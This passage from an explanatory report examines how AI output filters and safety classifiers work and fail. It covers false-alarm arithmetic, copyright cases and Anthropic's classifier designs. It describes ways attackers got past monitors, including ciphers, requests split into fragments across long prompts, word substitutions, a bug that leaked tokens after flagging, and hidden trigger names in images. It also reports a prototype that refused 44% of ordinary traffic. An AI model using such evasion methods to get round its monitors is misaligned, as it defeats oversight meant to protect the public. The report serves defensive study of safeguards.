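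The loss in accuracy also depends on the task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA, which requires the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mainly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment with an agentic task, in which the model carries out a series of steps on its own, several jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. The accuracy lost to encoding may therefore hinder someone who needs help with a long project, even if it hardly affects the answer to a factual question. All these results come from Claude models answering harmless questions, which Zhu and colleagues used in place of dangerous ones.

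None of these tests measured copying. A strong model might reproduce a memorised passage almost as accurately in encoded form as in plain text, because the task requires recall more than reasoning. But a model recalls each word from the words before it, and disguising those words can disrupt recall, as prompts in capital letters did for GPT-3 in the 2022 tests.

An attacker also has to get the encoded answer past the monitor. Zhu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier, using 25 harmful biology requests. For most of the jailbreaks, the classifier stopped nearly all attempts. Some complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The most successful jailbreak did not encode the request. It got through at least 92% of the time on every model the classifier protected, and reduced the model's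 accuracy by less than 5%.

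## False alarms and the choice of threshold

An operator can catch more copies by lowering the match threshold or accepting looser matches. Either change also blocks more acceptable text, such as software licences, boilerplate code, quotations and stock phrases. The increase depends on how often ordinary writing happens to match something already published.

### How often ordinary answers match the web

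*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* compared language models' answers to 3,696 everyday requests with ten terabytes of web text from before April 2022. Almost every answer contained a run of 30 characters that also appeared in that text, so a filter that blocked matches of that length would block nearly all of them. Raising the threshold to 100 characters would reduce the share blocked to about 2.5%, and raising it to 1,000 would reduce it to about 0.01%, or one answer in 10,000.

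The lowest of these thresholds, 30 characters, would be useless because almost all the human writing in the study also contained a match that long. At 50 characters, some matches are rare phrases and others are common ones. Claude 3 Opus wrote "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a handful of web pages. A small Llama model wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", a stock phrase of about the same length. A filter that measures only length would treat the two alike.

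The same threshold also affects some users much more than others. On average, more than 27% of the text in encyclopedia-style articles fell within matches of at least 50 characters, while half the short stories written from a Reddit forum's prompts contained no such match. News articles about events before a model's training cutoff overlapped with text on the web almost twice as much as articles about later events. The overlap for later events can't come from memorised reports of them, so much of it is probably conventional phrasing.

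Still, a low threshold would catch some real copying. In the typical human text, none of the writing fell within a 50-character match, but for some models the figure was as high as 7.5%. The average for human film reviews was also above 7%, mainly because some reviewers had plagiarised. The researchers checked 135 reviews that overlapped almost entirely with web text, and 122 were copies of other reviews.

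Raising the threshold stops a filter from flagging most stock phrases, but long matches can be acceptable too. Six of the nine longest matches contained code, including 1,024 characters that Claude 3 Haiku wrote for a tutorial on setting up a web server. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's longest match was a quotation. Models attributed some quotations correctly and others wrongly or not at all, but a string comparison gives the same result in each case.

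Later studies have used models with public training data. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) checks n-grams from OLMo and Pythia answers against the models' own training data, so it does not need web text as a substitute. It combines the share of new n-grams with a quality score, since random words would otherwise count as highly original. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) points out that such measures may count a paraphrase as new text, just as filters do.

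### How small error rates add up

A filter that checks many spans of a response has many chances to make a mistake. If each acceptable span has a probability p of triggering a false alarm, and the filter checks W spans, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)^W

An answer of 500 tokens contains 491 runs of ten tokens. If one run in a thousand triggers a false alarm, the answer has a 39% chance of triggering at least one. At one in ten thousand, the chance is 4.8%. At 1%, roughly the error rate of MemFree's Bloom filter, it is more than 99%, so a filter that discarded the whole answer instead of one word would block almost every answer of this length.

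To wrongly block only 1% of such answers, the filter would need an error rate of about one in 49,000 per run. A Bloom filter could achieve this with about 22 bits per entry instead of 9.6. But more memory would not stop the filter from blocking stock phrases, because they are in the index.

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, which is reasonable for random errors in a Bloom filter but not for stock phrases, because neighbouring runs share nine of their ten tokens. A common phrase of 14 tokens triggers five false alarms in a row. If all false alarms came in groups of five, the chance for the 500-token answer would fall from 39% to about 9%. The formula also uses one value of p for every span, so it understates the risk for an encyclopedia article and overstates it for a short story.

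False alarms are still a problem in long tasks, even if each answer is unlikely to trigger one. A coding agent that produces 50 answers, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 39% chance of at least one interruption.

### Licences that Claude could not write

Anthropic says in its help page *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* that these errors generally come from its efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material. It acknowledges that they also affect people who aren't trying to copy anything.

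Several of those people were adding a licence to their software. The GNU licences explicitly allow anyone to copy them word for word, and a programmer who uses one is supposed to include the full text. In *Tell HN*, a May 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, freedomben reported that Claude had failed to add the GNU Affero licence to three projects. A user of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, had a similar problem in early 2026 and complained in *How to turn this off?* that the error stopped the agent completely, in one case over a licence file. Cursor's staff confirmed that the block came from Anthropic.

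A Reddit user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the full text of 13 licences, according to gentic.news. Claude's output filter blocked eight, including the GNU General Public License and the Apache licence, and allowed five, including the MIT licence. Length may explain the difference, since all five licences that passed are short. The site describes the blocked licences as "copyleft", meaning that they require modified versions to stay under the same terms, but the Apache licence has no such requirement.

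### Gemini users and their own documents

Developers have reported similar problems with Gemini's RECITATION stops. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas describes trying to translate or edit material from a personal website. Every source Gemini cited as a match was a page on that website. Someone replied on Google's forum that there was no way to bypass the check, and suggested retrying or raising the temperature.

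That advice may not help much. The study of everyday requests found that copying hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 0.7, though it did not test higher settings. In *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, a user searching personal documents found that the same prompt failed every time.

Some tasks require the model to copy text exactly. In *Recitation Error Issue w/ Audio*, a user had been testing Gemini's transcription with "Arthur the Rat", a standard passage that people read aloud in studies of American dialects. The recording comes with an accurate transcript, so it is useful for counting errors. Gemini then began to block the passage, perhaps because the transcript is also online. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a company was extracting text from documents that it had the right to use. Explaining this in the prompt didn't help, and the company asked Google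 for a way to exempt approved material.

The errors can also begin without warning. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee describes processing 24,000 PDF files from the US Food and Drug Administration's website before many requests failed. Gemini cited a patent application that the developer was not using. The prompt had not changed, so Google may have changed the model or the filter, or the new files may have differed from the earlier ones.

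Two reports from June 2026 suggest that the problem continued in newer models. Daniel's *finishReason* describes a legal assistant that summarises contracts, leases and court reports uploaded by its users. Gemini 3 Flash increasingly cut off its answers partway through. In one case, the prompt was about 255,000 tokens long and the answer stopped after 347 tokens. The developer's software could not read the format of the response, so users saw only a generic error.

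The other developer was using Gemini 3.5 Flash to label accounting entries. The log in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* shows that a batch of 500 entries failed three times. The developer's program split the batch in half, and one half failed three times. The program split that half again, and each part failed three times. All 12 failures carried the RECITATION code. Other large batches went through. The log does not show what the filter matched.

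These individual reports can't be used to estimate how often the filter makes mistakes, because people rarely post when a filter works and nobody checked the developers' claims about their rights. A user's own lease may also contain standard clauses from a published template. The reports do show that the filter can interrupt legitimate work, and that changing the match threshold would not always fix this. A complete transcript of a published speech will exceed any practical threshold, whether or not the user has permission to copy it.

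A filter could instead ignore text that the user has already supplied. The study of everyday requests similarly subtracted any overlap with the prompt before counting matches. Claude's filter may do something like this. In *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, mccoyb found that Claude could write the licence once the user had pasted it into the prompt. This exemption would be fairly safe, because repeating a text to someone who already has it reveals nothing new. For a recording, it would cover the transcript only if the filter could compare the transcript with the audio.

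### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would start to answer, then delete its text and show "I'm unable to produce a response." Users soon found five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that certain names ended a chat in any context but caused no problem through OpenAI's API, the interface for outside developers. The models could therefore write these names, and a filter in the consumer app was blocking them.

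The filter probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and the dispute ended in April 2023 after OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. A few months later, Ars Technica noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding when it reached his name. If OpenAI used this block to resolve the complaint, it was much broader than the complaint, because it also prevented ChatGPT from giving the true account.

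The reasons for blocking the other names are less clear. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, but he had not sued. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Zittrain, another law professor, said he had not asked for a block, and nobody found a convincing reason for Faber, a television news anchor. Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, was not blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* therefore dismissed Ars Technica's explanation as speculation. Ars Technica's reporter, Benj Edwards, replied that OpenAI knew of his articles and had never disputed them.

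OpenAI gave two explanations, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). It first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and it unblocked David Mayer's name in early December. The other five names still stopped ChatGPT then, and OpenAI would not comment on individual cases.

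Many people are called David Mayer, and a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had already had trouble with a different name filter, a terrorism watch list, because a Chechen rebel on it had used his name as an alias. The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reports that, according to his family, the confusion had disrupted his travel, bank transactions and academic correspondence. He died in 2023, and OpenAI would not say whether ChatGPT's block was related to his case.

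Anyone could also trigger the filter on purpose to stop ChatGPT from working for someone else. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the AI company Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and an ordinary user would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website's owner might be able to keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding one of the names to it.

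### Why rare dangers favour narrow filters

False alarms outnumbered correct catches in GitHub's 2021 study, and the imbalance can be far greater when a monitor looks for dangerous requests. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of which are dangerous. If it detects 95 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day.

The monitor would still raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Reviewing every flag, at five minutes each, would take more than 100 people working eight hours a day. If the monitor blocked flagged exchanges automatically, it would interrupt about 105 harmless exchanges for every dangerous one.

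In general, if b is the share of exchanges that are dangerous, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

A higher detection rate barely improves this result. Even if the monitor caught all 100 dangerous exchanges, about 99% of its flags would still be false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

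An operator can get closer to that by monitoring fewer subjects. Suppose 80 of the 100 dangerous exchanges concern one subject, which accounts for 1% of all traffic. If the monitor checked only that subject, with the same error rates, it would detect 76 dangerous exchanges and raise about 100 false alarms, so 43% of its flags would be correct. The operator would avoid 99% of the false alarms but miss 19 more dangerous exchanges each day.

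This estimate is optimistic, because harmless questions about a dangerous subject are harder to distinguish from dangerous ones. If the false-alarm rate within the subject were 1% instead of 0.1%, only 7% of the flags would be correct. The operator would then have a reason to narrow the filter again, perhaps by blocking detailed instructions but not general explanations.

According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, one of the two categories that its cybersecurity filter blocks covers activities with little or no legitimate defensive use, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Almost nobody has a good reason to request this, so blocking it interrupts little legitimate work. A broader rule would interrupt more, even if the filter applied it correctly.

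## What contracts and courts rest on the filters

Copy filters make both kinds of error, but companies and courts still rely on them. Microsoft and GitHub promise to defend many business customers against copyright claims over what their AI products write. For several products, customers qualify only if they keep a filter switched on. Judges and regulators have also considered what AI companies do to stop copying.

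### The filter as a condition of legal protection

Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment is an indemnity, a promise to bear the cost of a legal claim against someone else. Under the terms in Microsoft's *For Online Services*, customers lose this protection if they disable or evade the product's filters, lack the rights to the material they put in, or use the output in a way they should know is likely to infringe. The commitment also excludes trademark claims.

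Customers who can configure a product's safety systems have further duties, which Microsoft publishes in a separate document, *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. The table shows the filter settings Microsoft required in April 2026. Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for building products on OpenAI's models.

| Product and use | Required setting | Output flagged only after the user has seen it |
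|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Block matches, or show them and comply with the licences cited | No separate rule |
| Azure OpenAI, writing code | Block or show matches, complying with cited licences if shown; block jailbreaks | Protected only if the customer complies with the cited licence |
| Azure OpenAI, open-ended writing | Block matches; block jailbreaks | Not protected |

Azure OpenAI customers must also instruct the model to avoid infringement, test their product for copied content and deal with any significant, continuing copying they find. Customers who are sued must give Microsoft the test report. Microsoft doesn't require a particular test or set a maximum rate of copying.

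These duties apply even to customers who keep the default settings, according to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) by SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy. Customers need no extra steps for products with fixed safety systems. Because the list of requirements is separate from the contract, Microsoft can change it without rewording the contract, though it generally gives customers of existing services six months to adapt.

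GitHub originally protected its direct customers only if they chose the Block setting. In September 2024 it removed that condition from the Copilot contract and referred customers to Microsoft's list, according to a copy of GitHub's *Updates to Customer Terms*. Customers could then see matching code without losing their protection, provided they followed the code's licence.

### Who and what the indemnity leaves out

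GitHub offers the indemnity to customers on its Business and Enterprise plans. An older Microsoft FAQ excludes free and consumer products, even those called Copilot. It also excludes custom-built Copilots, but Microsoft has since added Copilot Studio, its tool for building them, to the commitment. Since July 2025, GitHub has covered preview features for customers with volume licences, but GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) says the change does not affect individual users.

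GitHub and Microsoft describe the protection for edited code differently. In its guide for businesses, GitHub promises to defend "unmodified suggestions", which would exclude much of the code that programmers use. Microsoft's contract excludes modified output only if the customer knew, or should have known, that the modified version was likely to infringe.

It is also unclear how the conditions apply to Copilot's agents, some of which cannot block matches. A customer who selects Block appears to meet the requirement on Microsoft's list, because the requirement concerns the setting, not whether the product applies it. But if an agent's log listed a match and the customer ignored it, Microsoft could argue that the customer should have known about the risk. Spark provides no references, so its users would have no cited licence to follow.

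The indemnity is evidence that Microsoft expects the cost of claims to be manageable. It requires customers to use the filters. Microsoft can make the promise without knowing how many copies its filters miss, because few misses lead to lawsuits and the contract excludes customers who deliberately evade the filters.

### A filter that nobody challenged

The US case *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how a filter can help a company in court. Three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, a use of copyrighted work that US law permits without a licence. He did not extend that protection to the pirated books Anthropic had kept in a central library.

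Alsup assumed that the models had retained compressed copies of the books. But Anthropic had placed filtering software between the models and the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. Alsup compared the filtering to the limits Google placed on how much of a book people could read through its search service. He added that the case would have been different if the outputs had been infringing.

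The ruling is weak evidence that the filter worked, because Alsup relied on what the plaintiffs had not alleged and did not test the software. Within three months, researchers using a jailbreak had extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The absence of a complaint therefore did not show what a determined user could obtain, although the extraction does not show that ordinary users were receiving copied books.

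Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, and Judge Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement did not release claims over infringing outputs.

### An agreement to repair the filter

Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic in October 2023, partly because Claude had reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement between the two sides that requires Anthropic to maintain its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. If the publishers find that the guardrails are not working, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and explain what it will do.

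The agreement resolved only part of the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is pending. In March 2025, Lee refused the other part, which would have stopped Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics. The infringement claims continued.

This arrangement allows for occasional guardrail failures and gives the publishers a way to report them. It works reasonably well for lyrics because publishers can ask Claude for their own songs and recognise the results. It would work much less well for weapons instructions, since the first sign of a failure might be an attack.

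### Whether a copy must be identical

In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot in *Doe v. GitHub*. One claim relied on a US law against removing copyright information, such as an author's name or licence terms, from a work. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed this claim in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. Their claim that the companies had broken open-source licences survived.

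The programmers argue that the law does not require an identical copy, and that small changes should not excuse removing an author's name. The companies reply that output which differs from the original is a different work, so no copyright information has been removed from it. In September 2024, Tigar paused the case so that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, could consider the question.

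The answer affects how much legal protection an exact-match filter provides. If only identical copies count, a filter that blocks them removes most of the risk from this type of claim, even if it lets through the same function with its variables renamed. If near-verbatim copies count too, the company still risks claims over the altered copies that the filter misses. The dispute does not settle what counts as ordinary copyright infringement, which does not require identical copies.

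### Lyrics from simple questions in Munich

In a case brought by GEMA, a society that licenses music rights, a Munich regional court held OpenAI responsible for altered copies (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). The judgment concerns nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Männer".

GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, and sometimes then asked for the chorus or a particular verse. They turned off web search, so ChatGPT could not have fetched the lyrics from a website. For the tests with GPT-4o, they also set up custom assistants with instructions describing them as experts who could reproduce lyrics correctly and completely. ChatGPT's versions differed from the originals, but the court found that they infringed copyright.

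OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying its prompts several times. LG München I accepted that responsibility might pass to a user who provokes a copy, but found these prompts too simple for that. It held OpenAI responsible for what the models produced because OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models. The court did not specify how elaborate a prompt must be before the user becomes responsible.

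The court also found that the models contained the lyrics, and that storing them there was a separate infringement. An output filter cannot remedy this, because it leaves the model unchanged. Two days after the judgment, jorgebalderas published a post reassuring Copilot customers, which quoted a statement that Copilot's models "do not contain any code". The Munich court had rejected a similar argument from OpenAI, finding that it did not matter that the model stored the lyrics as numerical parameters, because simple prompts could recover them.

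The judgment notes that researchers have found no way to completely stop models from generating memorised text or showing it to users. The court still ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, including in altered form, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts impose such fines only when a company is at fault, so a good filter might still help OpenAI avoid one. But the order prohibits the copying even if OpenAI makes reasonable efforts to prevent it.

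OpenAI's appeal was pending before Munich's higher regional court in mid-2026, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno in a second case brought by GEMA. For each of six songs, GEMA had given Suno the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no melody. LG München I (2026) records that GEMA submitted 176 identical prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 for "Big in Japan", but only four for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA then chose the outputs that showed the copying most clearly. The court held Suno liable for those outputs and for the copies in its models. GEMA can enforce parts of the judgment before it becomes final if GEMA provides financial security.

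Suno said it had measures to prevent infringement. GEMA replied that Suno had not yet introduced them when the lawsuit began, and that they addressed only the outputs, not the memorised songs in the model.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a standard of reasonable measures. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its copyright chapter commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training material. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, if the model is free and open-source, warn users in the documentation.

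The commitment applies whether a company uses the model in its own product or supplies it to others, so a filter built only into the company's own chatbot may not be enough if other developers can use the model without it. The chapter also requires a contact point where copyright holders can complain.

The code does not set a match threshold, a maximum miss rate or a test against users who try to evade the safeguards. The word "proportionate" lets regulators expect more from a large company than a small one, and consider false alarms as well as misses. But a company could meet this commitment with a filter that a skilled user can defeat.

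### Reasonable measures and determined users

A filter can make accidental copying rare without stopping someone who keeps trying. Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary answers would contain an infringing copy, and a filter catches 99% of them. Only one answer in 10 million would deliver a copy to a user. But if a user can make the model produce the copy every time, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, 300 attempts would give that user a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

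The first figure may be enough to show that a company took reasonable measures, but it is almost no help in judging the second situation, even though the filter is the same. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 300. A test of resistance therefore has to include people who are trying to defeat the filter and have enough time to change their methods.

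It is reasonable to accept the weaker standard in copyright. Courts can usually compensate an owner with money, often based on what a licence would have cost. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to disclose its revenue from the infringements so that GEMA could calculate damages. A determined user also gains little from extracting a novel that a shop sells for much less than the extraction would cost. A filter strict enough to stop every such user would block many more quotations, software licences and documents that people have a right to copy.

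Compensation has limits even in copyright. Owners cannot claim for copies they never discover, and most chatbot conversations are private. A programmer whose code appears in someone else's product may not be able to afford a lawsuit. These limits are reasons to require better reporting and easier claims, but a missed copy is still not necessarily a disaster.

The case is much weaker when a model has memorised someone's medical history, because damages cannot make the information private again. It fails for serious help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. One success might be enough to cause that harm, no payment could reverse it, and the people seeking such help have strong reasons to keep trying. A developer of a safety monitor therefore needs evidence that persistent, skilled attackers fail, and neither an indemnity nor a record of few complaints provides it.

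## Trained classifiers for dangerous content

A copy filter looks for particular texts, which can be listed in an index, but no index could list every text that a safety monitor needs to catch. Developers therefore train classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful.

Agreeing on what to block is also harder. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The model's safeguards block the first two groups, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The high-risk group includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems and report the weaknesses. Blocking these requests hinders legitimate testers as well as criminals.

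A developer can later change its mind about what to block. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% to curb false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Most of the earlier blocks were therefore unnecessary by the new standard.

People can even disagree about whether a classifier has missed dangerous content, whereas anyone can check for copied code by comparing the two files. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

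Because a single miss could be disastrous, developers can also justify more false alarms than users would tolerate from a copy filter.

### DNA orders and their index

Some safety checks do rely on an index. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, as *Beyond sequence similarity* explains. This screening has the same weakness as a copy filter, because AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks less like the original. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, 2025) showed that existing screening software could not reliably detect such redesigns. The researchers generated about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, and the software missed many of them. They then developed and deployed patches, but the patched software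 still missed about 3% of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

The researchers worked entirely on computers, so they don't know how many of the altered proteins would function. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested harmless stand-ins for dangerous proteins and concluded that design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it stays active and avoids detection. *Beyond sequence similarity* recommends that screeners also predict what a sequence would do, whatever it resembles, which is similar to what safety classifiers are meant to do for text.

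### Training data from written rules

The best-documented classifiers for dangerous content come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what to permit and what to block. For example, the classifiers should permit explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

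The researchers used language models to turn these rules into training data. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote questions covering each rule, with both harmless and harmful answers. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, often several at once. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like, they added harmless conversations collected from contractors.

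With this method, a developer doesn't need to collect real requests for weapons, and can respond to a new threat by writing a new rule and generating more examples. But the training data contains only the kinds of attack that the researchers and their models produced.

### An input classifier and a streaming output classifier

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One, the input classifier, checked the user's prompt. It blocked harmful questions. It also blocked attempts to agree on a code with the model, because anyone who had not seen the prompt might then be unable to read the answer.

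The output classifier checked the answer without the prompt. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so the classifier had to run before the answer was complete. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer as soon as the estimate passed a threshold.

A streaming classifier can't take back a decision to stop, so one mistaken high score ends a harmless answer even if every later score would have been low. In training, Sharma and colleagues first scored the classifier on its estimate at each token separately, which made learning stable. They gradually switched to scoring its highest estimate so far, because that determines whether the system stops an answer in real use.

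### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack a prototype and search for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past safeguards on most target questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to make a weapon, and could not easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

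The company invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. It gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got answers to all ten. A language model graded each answer by counting how many important details it shared with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's average.

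None of the 113 reports participants submitted had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

One report that at first seemed to have succeeded on every question depended on a programming error, which let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Flagging an answer correctly therefore may not protect anyone if the system keeps sending it.

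The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. This high refusal rate probably helps explain why it was hard to get harmful requests past the prototype.

The researchers built a second version with improved training data and thresholds, which covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and with the classifiers it blocked 95%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to produce answers.

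This is good evidence that the classifiers could recognise unfamiliar attacks, although about 280 of the attempts got through. The evidence is limited because a program had generated the attempts in advance, and nobody could study this version's refusals and adapt.

Sharma and colleagues argue that even partial protection would hinder a long project. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all reports. If building a weapon took ten steps, and a person had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. They present such a calculation only as an illustration, and independence is a generous assumption. A person who fails at one step can try another jailbreak or look for the missing information elsewhere.

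### What got past the older system

Further attacks on this two-classifier design revealed two weaknesses, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper on its successor. Some attackers split a harmful request into fragments and scattered them through a long, harmless-looking prompt, such as a collection of code. The input classifier let the fragments through, and the model put them back together.

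Others used word substitutions, so that a chemical might be called a food flavouring. The output classifier did not receive the prompt that explained the substitutions, and without it an answer about flavourings looked harmless.

Attackers could combine the two methods, though this made the model's answers less accurate.

### Judging the answer together with the prompt

Cunningham and colleagues' solution was an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes, it checks the answer in batches of tokens, each time along with the whole conversation up to that point. The system stores its earlier calculations so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every batch.

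Giving the classifier the prompt and the answer together helps with both weaknesses. If a user asks the model to call a chemical a flavouring, the classifier can use that instruction to interpret the answer. If the user splits a request into fragments, the model often has to reassemble them at the start of its answer, and the result tends to look like the ciphers that the classifier learned to block. The researchers found that their existing input classifier worked well without new training when they gave it the answer too.

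They compared the exchange classifier with a rebuilt version of the older system by offering bounties again, this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer at least six of the eight with half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one.

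Four of the 13 attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

### The two-stage cascade

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model had to process every answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which determines whether to block them.

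A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computing, and the user never notices it. The researchers could therefore set the first stage to flag about 10% of all traffic, a rate that would be too high if each flag meant a refusal. The small classifier used about a third as much computing as the large one. Checking everything with the small one and a tenth of it with the large one takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much computing as checking everything with the large one.

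However, the second classifier cannot catch an attack that the first stage misses, because it never receives the exchange. If each stage independently detected 95% of attacks, the cascade would detect only about 90%. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks, but it may still miss new ones.

### A probe inside the guarded model

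The final system replaced the small classifier with something much cheaper. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text internally. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight that it learned in training, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability:

z = w · a + b

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

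Here a is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A score z of 0 means a probability of 50%, 4 means about 98%, and −4 means about 2%.

The probe adds almost no computation because the guarded model has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the version with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

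Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so the researchers averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens.

They also had to deal with a problem in the labels, which applied to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared paragraph, since half the examples containing it carry the label "harmful". The researchers instead weighted each token's contribution to the training error by its own score:

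weight of token t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^(z) over all tokens in the exchange)

Under this formula, a token with an average score of 4 counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe therefore incurs little penalty for giving the harmless paragraph a low score, even if the answer later becomes dangerous. A high score anywhere in a harmless answer incurs a large penalty, which is appropriate because one high score could interrupt the user.

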